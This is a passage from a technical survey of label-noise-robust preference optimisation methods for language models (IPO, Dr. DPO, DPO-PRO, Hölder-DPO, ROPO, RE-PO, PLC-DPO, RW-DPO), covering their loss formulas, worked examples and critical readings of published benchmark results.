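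### IPO's fixed target

IPO needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its loss, (m − 1)², pushes the margin m of every pair towards 1. The target is ½ in some papers, which only rescales β.

IPO's target comes from training the model to produce responses with a high probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. DPO instead trains for a high reward, and in the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins has an infinitely high reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best model under IPO's goal, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to exp(p/τ). Here p is the response's average chance of beating one from a fixed comparison model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

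Suppose the comparison model picks each of two responses half the time, and one always beats the other. The winner has p = 0.75, because it wins half of its comparisons and ties with itself in the rest, and the loser has p = 0.25. The target is therefore a 0.5/τ increase in the gap between their log-probabilities, which is a margin of 1 when β = 2τ. The target can't go any higher, because the labels are already unanimous. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites an artificial test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

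IPO's fixed target has two drawbacks. Chen and colleagues show that a model with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. With β = 0.1, reaching the target shifts the difference in log-probability by 10 towards the chosen response, so a rejected response that started 50 ahead is still 40 ahead. IPO also controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that each probability can still drift far from the reference model's.

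IPO keeps its target at 1 however many labels are wrong, so it has no way to correct for flipped labels. This is consistent with its mixed results in comparisons with DPO.

### Dr. DPO

Distributionally robust optimisation prepares a model for a range of datasets that differ slightly from the recorded one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, used it to derive Dr. DPO, whose loss is

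−β′ log [average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′)].

With β′ = 1, this is the log of the average probability, whereas DPO averages the log probabilities. A label with very low probability under the model can therefore add a very large term to DPO's loss, but it can lower the average probability only slightly.

In the gradient, each pair's usual weight is multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divided by the average of that factor. In the example with a margin of 2, setting β′ = 1 makes the correct label's weight proportional to 0.12 × 0.88 and the flipped label's to 0.88 × 0.12, so the two are equal. With β′ = 0.5, the correct label counts about seven times as much as the flipped one. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO.

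Wu and colleagues describe this as protection against the worst case. A worst-case method normally gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest loss, but Dr. DPO gives them less. It reweights the data to fit the model as well as possible, within a limited distance of the original dataset. A correctly labelled pair that the model fits poorly therefore loses influence in the same way as a flipped one.

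Dr. DPO also amplifies majority preferences. If 74% of the labels on many similar pairs favour one response, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 pushes the learned preference towards 100%. This is correct only if the minority labels are mistakes rather than real differences in taste.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Preference accuracy, 0% and 40% flips | Win rate, 0% and 40% flips |
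|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6%, 55.2% | 54.4%, 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5%, 55.3% | 51.5%, 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4%, 57.1% | 52.2%, 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2%, 58.8% | 56.7%, 61.7% |

Dr. DPO has the best figure in every column, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points as the flip rate rose to 40%, almost as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of its advantage was present with the original labels, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors in HH-RLHF itself. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Even a method that undid every flip would only have matched its score on the original labels.

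IPO was more accurate than DPO when 30% of the labels were flipped (61.5% against 58.5%). On MT-Bench, IPO did slightly better than DPO with the original labels but worse with 40% flipped.

The developer has to choose β′ but doesn't need to know the flip rate. Wu and colleagues recommend a default of 1 and found that lower values worked better as more labels were flipped. Their theoretical guarantee weakens rapidly as β′ falls, so low values need more data. In their experiments, lowering DPO's own β helped when the reference model had learned from poor-quality text, but it did not make up for flipped labels.

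### DPO-PRO

DPO-PRO ("DPO with preference robustness") is most conservative on pairs where judges disagree. For each pair, it needs a soft score q, an estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. A developer can get q by asking several people, asking a language model several times, or converting a reward model's scores.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* derives the loss by imagining an opponent who can shift q by up to √(ρ q(1 − q)), where ρ is a setting. The opponent always shifts it against the model's current preference, because that raises the loss. The result simplifies to

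q ℓ(m) + (1 − q) ℓ(−m) + √(ρ q(1 − q)) · |m|,

with a cap on the last coefficient that keeps the shifted probability between 0 and 1. The last term penalises confidence in either direction. With ρ = 0.1, its coefficient is 0.16 when judges are evenly split, 0.09 when 90% agree and zero when they are unanimous.

At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's penalty lowers the best margin from 2.2 to 1.4 when 90% of judges prefer a response, and to zero when only 60% do. The method in effect ignores every preference between 35% and 65%, and at ρ = 0.3 it ignores those between 26% and 74%. When the judges are unanimous (q is 0 or 1), the penalty disappears. DPO-PRO is therefore the same as ordinary DPO on the usual dataset with one label per pair, unless the developer smooths the labels first.

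*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports larger tests by the same team. They trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback pairs with soft scores from a reward model. GPT-4o-mini then compared Phi-3-mini's answers with the chosen responses.

| Method | 0% flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
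| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO beat DPO only when 60% of the labels were flipped. Most labels then favour the worse response, so a method gains simply by learning less from them. A flip rate of 30% is closer to real conditions, and at that rate every version of DPO-PRO did worse than DPO.

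There is some doubt about the Dr. DPO baseline, because an appendix to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* gives its formula with the opposite sign, which would increase the weight of flipped pairs. But the results look more like what the original Dr. DPO would produce. It beat DPO at 30% flips and did worse than DPO at 60%, as expected of a method that favours the majority label.

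### The public-health task

Both papers also tested DPO-PRO on a problem from ARMMAN, a nonprofit organisation in India that sends health information to mothers by phone. Its health workers can make only 210 live calls a week to a group of 2,100 mothers. A language model receives an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" and writes a short formula that scores the mothers. A planning algorithm then turns the formula into a call schedule.

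GPT-4o-mini labelled 9,500 pairs of formulas by comparing the schedules they produced. It judged each pair ten times to give a soft score. It also made the comparisons used to calculate the final win rates against schedules from the dataset's own formulas.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 0% and 30% flips | Phi-3-mini, 0% and 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0%, 45.0% | 15.4%, 13.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0%, 54.8% | 15.9%, 12.1% |
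| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | Not tested | 14.2%, 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | Not tested | 13.5%, 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 35.3%, 63.9% | 17.7%, 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | Not tested | 15.7%, 17.8% |

With Llama 3, DPO-PRO scored 20 points lower than DPO with the original labels and 19 points higher when 30% were flipped. With Phi-3-mini, the best setting was ρ = 0.1 without flips and ρ = 0.3 with them, and results didn't steadily improve or worsen as ρ increased. Eight of the ten differences from DPO with Phi-3-mini are below two points, and the results table gives no standard errors, so much of the Phi-3-mini ranking may be due to chance.

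Kim and colleagues also evaluated Phi-3-mini by the reward each schedule earned under human-written formulas. On that measure, every setting of DPO-PRO beat DPO at both noise levels. But every method, including DPO, also scored higher after 30% of the labels were flipped. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already very noisy and that extra noise stopped the models from fitting accidental patterns in them. If so, the 0% column doesn't represent clean data, and the task is a poor guide to how much performance DPO-PRO loses when labels are good.

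### Hölder-DPO

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) set a stricter standard for robustness, under which the influence of a flipped label should fall to zero as the model becomes surer that the label is wrong. They prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO do not meet this standard. They also list Dr. DPO as failing, but in Wu and colleagues' formula, the weight of a pair does approach zero when the model strongly contradicts its label, provided that the model fits most other pairs well.

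Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, is the average over pairs of

−(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ).

This weights each pair in proportion to σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)². At the default setting, γ = 2, a correct label and a flipped one get equal weight at any margin, and a higher γ favours the correct one. Like Dr. DPO, the method can also give little weight to a correct label when the model still ranks the pair the other way.

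Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 64.7% with a 12-billion-parameter model when 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual chat dataset, were flipped. Dr. DPO reached 62.0%, DPO 60.2% and rDPO 59.9%. Hölder-DPO also beat rDPO on the film-review task, scoring 0.94 at 40% flips, although rDPO reached 0.99 in Chowdhury and colleagues' test. Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, and Chowdhury and colleagues for about one and a half. The longer training may have made rDPO's unbounded loss more harmful, or the two teams may have assumed different flip rates.

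Hölder-DPO can be trained without knowing the flip rate and can estimate it afterwards. The estimate assumes that a good model gives flipped labels almost no probability, which isn't true when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. The estimate also depends on γ. When the true rate on the film reviews was 40%, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. For HH-RLHF, Fujisawa and colleagues estimate a flip rate of about 25%, which is close to other published figures, but the default γ may have made this estimate too low.

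### Dynamic target margins

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, replaces SimPO's fixed target with one that varies from pair to pair. It raises the target for pairs with a large reward difference and lowers it for pairs with a small one, so clear pairs count for more and ambiguous pairs for less. A setting τ limits how far the targets can differ. Sun and colleagues show that γ-PO is roughly equivalent to label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. The method also works with DPO.

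The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate but must tune τ. With Gemma 2 9B, scores rose until τ reached about 20, then fell.

Lowering the target barely reduces the weight of a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts. If the reward difference is −2, lowering the target from 1 to 0.5 reduces the pair's weight only from 0.95 to 0.92. This fits the results of the SimPO experiment described earlier, where γ-PO raised the average score by 2.1 points with the original labels and by 1.6 points with 20% of them flipped. So γ-PO improved training generally but didn't make it less sensitive to wrong labels.

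### The cost when most labels are right

Sun and colleagues also compared several losses without flipping any labels. Each starting model generated five answers per prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Such pairs should have fewer wrong labels than pairs whose two answers are similar in quality. Each score below is the mean of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard score.

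| Starting model | DPO | IPO | "rDPO" | γ-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 35.2 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 31.4 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

IPO lowered scores by five to eight points on three of the four models. The loss in the "rDPO" column barely lowered them on these pairs, but it is unclear which loss that was, because the formula that Sun and colleagues print under that name is cDPO's. If they did run cDPO, its results here are much better than in the HH-RLHF experiments, where it scored below DPO.

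Fujisawa and colleagues used another way to measure how much a robust loss reduces performance. They used Hölder-DPO to remove suspected errors from HH-RLHF, then trained models with several methods on the remaining pairs. Ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned data had a higher win rate than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

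## Can a method find individual wrong labels and repair them?

A loss function can reduce the harm from flipped labels without identifying them. Other methods check each pair separately, then drop the suspect pairs, give them less weight or reverse their labels. Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) checks pairs using features such as response length, while most of the newer methods use the model's own margin.

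Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a partly trained model may rank a pair correctly even when the pair's label is flipped. The margin, which is the model's score for the response labelled as preferred minus its score for the other response, is then negative. The more negative the margin, the more suspect the label.

When a label contradicts the model, the model may be wrong rather than the label. In the earlier example of labellers who chose the longer response half the time, the model learns to favour longer responses, so it disagrees with correct labels that prefer a better but shorter response. A repair method would weaken or reverse those labels, reinforcing the model's mistake. Luo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a minority of flips tied to one feature pulls DPO in the wrong direction. Their repair method starts from that DPO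 model and stays close to it.

In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train first on a cleaner subset chosen by consensus, then use the resulting model to relabel the other pairs. They call this method Semi-DPO. Methods can also use signals other than the margin. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), PerpCorrect compares the two responses' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model.

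### How much can one label reveal?

Even a perfect model could not find every flip. In the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeller picks the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin, the difference between the two responses' true rewards. A label that favours the worse response could therefore be a flip or an honest mistake, and it is impossible to tell which from one label.

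Suppose a label is equally likely to be flipped or not. Luo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate in telling the two cases apart is

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it contradicts the true preference. This rule fails exactly when the labeller's honest judgement was wrong, so the two formulas match.

Flips are usually less common than that, so a contradicted label is weaker evidence of a flip. The last column below uses an assumed flip rate of 20%.

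| True margin | Lowest error rate at even odds | Chance that a label favouring the worse response is a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

At a true margin of 1, a wrong label is more likely to be an honest mistake than a flip. Reversing honest mistakes is a problem because it makes the model more certain than the labellers are.

A method can find every flip among n pairs only if every true margin is at least slightly above log n, which is about 10 for the 19,852 pairs in the language-model test described below. At that margin, an honest labeller would make about one mistake in 20,000 comparisons, and many real pairs have much smaller margins. Real methods must also estimate d from an imperfect model, so they do worse than this limit. Collecting several labels per pair would make flips easier to find.

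### Dropping suspect pairs

ROPO (robust preference optimisation), from Liang and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It trains the model with a loss that limits the influence of suspect pairs, then drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. With ℓ(m) for the DPO loss, as before, ROPO's loss is

4α / (1 + α)² · [ℓ(m) + α σ(−m)],

where α is 14 in the main experiments.

ROPO's weight on a label peaks at a margin near zero and then falls as the model contradicts the label more strongly, whereas DPO's keeps rising. If the model correctly favours one response by a margin of 2, ROPO gives a correct label a weight of 0.40 and a flipped one 0.59, so the flipped label counts 1.5 times as much, compared with seven times under DPO. The weight is 0.27 when the model contradicts a label by a margin of 5, but it never drops below about 0.25, so the loss alone can't remove the influence of a wrong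 label.

ROPO's filter removes each pair with a suspected wrong label completely, which also discards the prompt. To make up for this, the model writes several new responses to each dropped prompt. ROPO pairs each new response with one of the two original responses, labels the new one as rejected, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This labelling assumes that the original responses are better than the model's own. Choosing the lowest loss also selects the pair that best fits what the model has already learned.

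When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on TL;DR, 60% of the pairs in the fifth with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 34% when they ranked pairs by DPO's loss. ROPO's filter was much more accurate, but 40% of the pairs it selected did not have flipped labels.

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on the same six combinations of model and dataset as DPO and IPO. ROPO's win rate fell by at most 3.4 points as the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, while DPO's fell by up to 21.6. Before any labels were flipped, ROPO already led DPO on TL;DR by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama 2. Liang and colleagues attribute such gains to errors in the original labels.

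In ROPO's results on UltraFeedback, the loss improved the win rate more than the filter did, although the paper calls the filter the most effective part of the method. With 40% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate was 82.7% with DPO and 86.3% with ROPO's loss alone. Adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding the replacement pairs lowered it slightly, to 87.7%.

ROPO drops the same share of pairs however many labels are wrong, so on a clean dataset it discards good data. The 2025 version of the paper adds four more practical kinds of noise and reports that ROPO beat every baseline under them too.

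### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep every pair and estimate the probability that its label is correct. Each annotator has a reliability η, the share of their labels that are correct. For a pair with margin m, the probability that the label is correct is

w = η σ(m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)].

The model then trains on w ℓ(m) + (1 − w) ℓ(−m), and η moves towards the average w of that annotator's labels. Statisticians call this technique, in which the two estimates improve together, expectation-maximisation. If a dataset doesn't record who labelled each pair, RE-PO treats all the labels as one annotator's.

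RE-PO reduces the influence of a suspect label but doesn't reverse it unless the annotator is wrong more than half the time. Cao and colleagues say that a low w turns the update towards the opposite preference, but the net weight in the label's direction is w − σ(m), which is positive whenever η is above one half. With the default starting value, η = 0.9, and a margin of −2, w is 0.55 and the net weight is 0.43, compared with 0.88 under DPO. RE-PO's update is the same as FA-DPO's with a flip probability of 1 − η.

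Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of η converge to the true values if the model's preferences are already exactly right. In practice the model is still learning, and the researchers warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as correct. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the estimates stayed close to the true values as they added noise.

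When no labels were deliberately flipped, RE-PO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of four losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO) by 1.3 to 7.0 points on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%, but changing either the starting reliability or the speed of its updates reduced the score to between 30.1% and 33.4%. The main experiments used the settings that scored best in this comparison, on the same benchmark, so the 7-point gain is probably somewhat too high.

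RE-PO also helped on the MultiPref dataset, where it could estimate the reliability of each of the 227 identified annotators. The length-controlled win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama 3 and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral.

### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction), from Cho and colleagues, adds a third possibility, that neither response is clearly better. It first standardises each margin using a running mean and standard deviation:

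z = (m − mean) / standard deviation.

It then gives the pair three scores:

- clean: z / 0.55
- flipped: −z / 0.55
- tied: −|z| / 1.15

Each score also includes a constant for how common that state (clean, flipped or tied) is expected to be. A softmax turns the three scores into shares that add up to 1. A clean pair gets the DPO loss, ℓ(m), and a flipped pair the reversed loss, ℓ(−m). A tied pair gets a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

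PLC-DPO mixes these three losses according to the shares, then blends the result with ordinary DPO. The blend depends on the size of the largest share, but ordinary DPO always keeps at least 15% of the weight. The first 7% of training uses DPO alone, because early margins contain little information. PLC-DPO needs no extra passes through the model, so training takes about as long as with DPO.

### A reliability weight from 0 to 1

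RW-DPO (reliability-weighted DPO), from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a weight w and models the probability of the recorded label as

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m).

This is FA-DPO's formula again, with w in place of 1 − ε(x). Setting w = 1 therefore gives ordinary DPO, and a w below 0.5 reverses the label. RW-DPO estimates w from the margin.

With no restriction, the best w for every contradicted label would be 0, and the method would reverse them all. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering w. It divides the margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, to get z. The agreement between model and label is a = tanh(z/2), which lies between −1 and 1. If a is zero or positive, w is 1. Otherwise the update is

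w = min{1, k(1 − a) / [2|a|(1 + k)]},

where k = (e^c − 1) · (1 − log w_old / log w_sat), or zero if that is negative.

RW-DPO reduces the weight of pairs with z below −c, where c is the cut-off. The other setting, w_sat, determines whether the most suspect labels can be reversed. In the language-model test, c was 0.85 and w_sat was 0.005, so w could not fall below 0.54 and RW-DPO never reversed a label.

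### One suspect pair under both methods

Cho et al. and Luo et al. both trained with β = 0.01, which keeps margins small. Suppose a pair has a margin of −0.4, the running mean is 0.2 and both estimates of the standard deviation are 0.4. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.60 in the label's direction.

For PLC-DPO, z is (−0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = −1.5. If the constants for the three states are equal, the shares are 0.4% clean, 97.8% flipped and 1.7% tied. After blending with DPO, the loss puts 19% of its weight on the recorded label and 81% on the reversed one. The model currently gives the recorded label a probability of σ(−0.4), or 40%, and this loss pushes it towards 19%. The net weight is 0.19 − 0.40 = −0.21, so PLC-DPO trains the model against the recorded label.

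For RW-DPO, z is −0.4/0.4 = −1, just beyond the cut-off. The agreement a is −0.46. The first update gives w = 0.91, and repeating the update brings w to 0.90. The pair's weight is then 0.45, about three quarters of its weight under DPO, and the pair still moves the model in the label's direction.

The table adds two more pairs from the same invented dataset. A negative number means that training pushes against the label.

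| Margin | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.45 |
| −1.2 | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the model slightly favours the response labelled as preferred, but PLC-DPO still treats the label as probably flipped because the pair's margin is below average. This suggests that PLC-DPO corrects many labels that the model does not contradict.

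### How PLC-DPO performs

Cho and colleagues compared six methods with DPO trained on the same data, in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. They did not add any flipped labels. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives average win rates.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
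| "rDPO" | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

PLC-DPO has the best average, but the 57 results come from only ten trained models per method, each tested on several benchmarks. PLC-DPO's advantage is large on two datasets and close to zero on the other two. It is also unclear which method the "rDPO" row refers to, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on controlling answer length for it, not the robust loss by Chowdhury and colleagues.

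Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They compared the resulting models' responses to the 80 Vicuna prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
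| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| "rDPO" | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |

With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of more than five points, so PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO is uncertain at any single flip rate. Both are clearly ahead of the other four methods when 20% or 30% of labels are flipped. The two were also close in a test on more prompts with 30% of labels flipped. Against DPO trained on the same data, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 72.3% on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix, while ROPO had 69.3% and 68.7%.

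Cho and colleagues also removed parts of PLC-DPO one at a time, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and the original UltraFeedback labels. The win rates against DPO are averages over four benchmarks:

- full method: 59.0%
- without the tied state: 57.6%
- without standardised margins: 57.5%
- lower weights for uncertain pairs, but no reversed or tied losses: 53.4%
- without the flipped state: 51.6%
- without the warm-up and the confidence-based blending: 48.9%

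The reversed loss therefore accounts for most of the gain, although nobody had flipped any labels in this data. The tied state adds little here but may matter more when a dataset contains many real ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equal score, PLC-DPO's win rate over same-data DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%.

### Does PLC-DPO confirm its own mistakes?

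Cho and colleagues checked for self-confirmation in several ways. With 20% of labels flipped, the average "flipped" share was 0.47 for pairs with flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher share than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Extending the DPO-only phase from 7% to 30% of training left that figure almost unchanged. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, the longer phase should have helped the method find more flips.

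On original UltraFeedback pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model not used in training, was also more likely to disagree with the label when the "flipped" share was high. But Skywork-Reward-V2 was also the judge in the main experiments, so the result shows that PLC-DPO moves labels towards the judge's preferences, which may not be correct.

PLC-DPO did worse in another test, in which Cho and colleagues flipped labels on pairs that they describe as hard and trained Qwen2.5-7B. With 5% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" share than an unflipped one only 29% of the time, so PLC-DPO tended to rate the flipped labels as more reliable than the others. The figure was 49% with 20% flipped and 59% with 30%.

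### RW-DPO in simulations

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO on simulated pairs, where they knew which labels were flipped and what the true preferences were. A list of numbers describes each pair, and the true preference is a set of weights on those numbers. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights. They chose every method's settings using a set of unflipped labels, which a developer might not have.

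Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the errors under random flips were:

- RW-DPO: 0.381
- PLC-DPO: 0.394
- rDPO: 0.406
- DPO: 0.632
- training on the correct labels: 0.162

RW-DPO improved on DPO almost entirely by estimating the strength of the preferences better. Both methods were about equally accurate on the direction of the weights, which determines how the pairs are ranked. This agrees with the earlier finding that random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, RW-DPO's error was 0.526, compared with 0.666 for DPO, and its estimate of the direction was slightly better. With 40% of labels flipped in this way, no method recovered the direction.

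RW-DPO found flips best when they were obvious, as the detection limit predicts. When Luo and colleagues flipped only labels with a true margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. When the minimum true margin was 1.5, it found 70% of the flips. With the 3.5 minimum, PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels, so only about a third of its flags were right.

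### The 2026 flipped-label benchmark

For their language-model test, Luo and colleagues used Cho and colleagues' code and training recipe. They flipped 0% to 30% of the labels at random in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the pairs for two epochs, repeating every run with three seeds. They gave rDPO and conservative DPO (cDPO) the true flip rate. They used Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare each model's answers with those of clean-label DPO on 2,000 prompts.

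| Method | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | Same as DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO | Same as DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO lost more than 15 points as the flip rate rose to 30%, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lost nothing. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO differed by no more than the variation between seeds. This is the strongest evidence so far that a method can protect a language model from random flips, although it comes from one small model and one dataset.

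The details don't fit the explanation that both methods found and repaired the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flips, so about 70% kept their full weight. At a flip rate of 10%, 24% of the pairs it flagged had flipped labels, rising to 40% at a flip rate of 20% and 50% at 30%. That is better than chance, but at least half of the flags were wrong at every rate.

PLC-DPO did no better than chance at directing its corrections to the flipped pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, those pairs received 30% of its total correction, and their share also matched the flip rate at the other rates tested. This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues' 73% figure, but the measurements differ. Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished model, which had trained on every pair twice and may have memorised many of the flipped labels. For RW-DPO, they used the weights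 from the second epoch, when the model had trained on each pair only once. This difference may explain part of RW-DPO's apparent advantage.

### Why do both methods beat clean-label DPO?

Both methods also beat clean-label DPO by about three to four points when no labels had been flipped. However, preference accuracy fell, when it should have risen if the gain came from repairing errors in the original UltraFeedback labels.

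| Method | Preference accuracy, 0% flips | Preference accuracy, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 65.1% | 61.2% |

The test labels may contain the same errors as the training labels, which could hide some improvement. But that doesn't explain why accuracy under the two repair methods fell by three to four points as the flip rate rose, while their win rates held steady.

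Cho and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether PLC-DPO works mainly by repairing labels. If it did, its advantage over DPO should be larger on datasets with more wrong labels. HH-Golden replaces the chosen responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, so it should contain fewer wrong labels. Yet with Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO beat DPO 72.7% of the time on HH-Golden and 56.5% on HH-RLHF.

Perhaps both methods let the model move further from the reference model. Contradictory pairs normally keep margins small, and Luo and colleagues note that giving these pairs less weight makes margins larger. Clean-label DPO also seems to have been undertrained after one epoch, when it beat its own two-epoch version only 37.8% of the time. With no added flips, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO reached about 49% against that two-epoch model after one epoch. They may have learned in one epoch some of what DPO needed two to learn.

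But extra movement can't explain all of the gain. When Cho and colleagues only rescaled DPO's margins, the average win rate was 51.2%, compared with 59.0% for the full method. Answer length may also contribute, since neither paper corrected these win rates for it.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first compares each repair method with a clean-label DPO model that has moved equally far from the reference model. The second applies RW-DPO's weights to randomly chosen pairs instead of the ones it flagged. If the win rate stayed the same with random pairs, it would not depend on finding the wrong labels.

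### What happens when a rival runs the method

Each method did well in its inventors' experiments, but the ranking often changed when other researchers tested them. ROPO's results vary the most. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compared it with DPO over ten seeds, using flip rates from 0% to 40%. ROPO's lead was only 1.3 to 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 2.6 to 4.5 points on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, the paper's own sigmoid loss, σ(−m), scored about one point higher than ROPO whenever labels were flipped. ROPO adds this same term to DPO's loss, so the term did slightly better there without ROPO's other parts. Nishimori and colleagues published the work in 2026 under a slightly shorter title.

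In Cho and colleagues' tests, ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but lost badly to DPO on HH-Golden and Nectar. With Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar, ROPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data, averaged over three benchmarks, was 25.9% with the original labels but 69.3% with 30% of them flipped. Dropping a fixed share of the data, as ROPO does, may be worthwhile only when many labels are wrong.

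RE-PO improved all four losses in Cao and colleagues' experiments but averaged slightly below DPO in Cho and colleagues' 57 comparisons. The low β in those comparisons may be one reason. RE-PO uses raw margins, and when they are close to zero, w stays close to η for every pair. RE-PO then treats every label almost the same, as cDPO does. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO avoid this problem by standardising their margins.

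PLC-DPO still clearly outperformed DPO when Luo and colleagues tested it on flipped labels. They used the original code, settings, training data and judge, so their result confirms that the original finding can be reproduced, but not that it holds under other conditions. No other team has yet tested RW-DPO.

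## How well does DPO work with fewer pairs, and can more pairs offset wrong labels?

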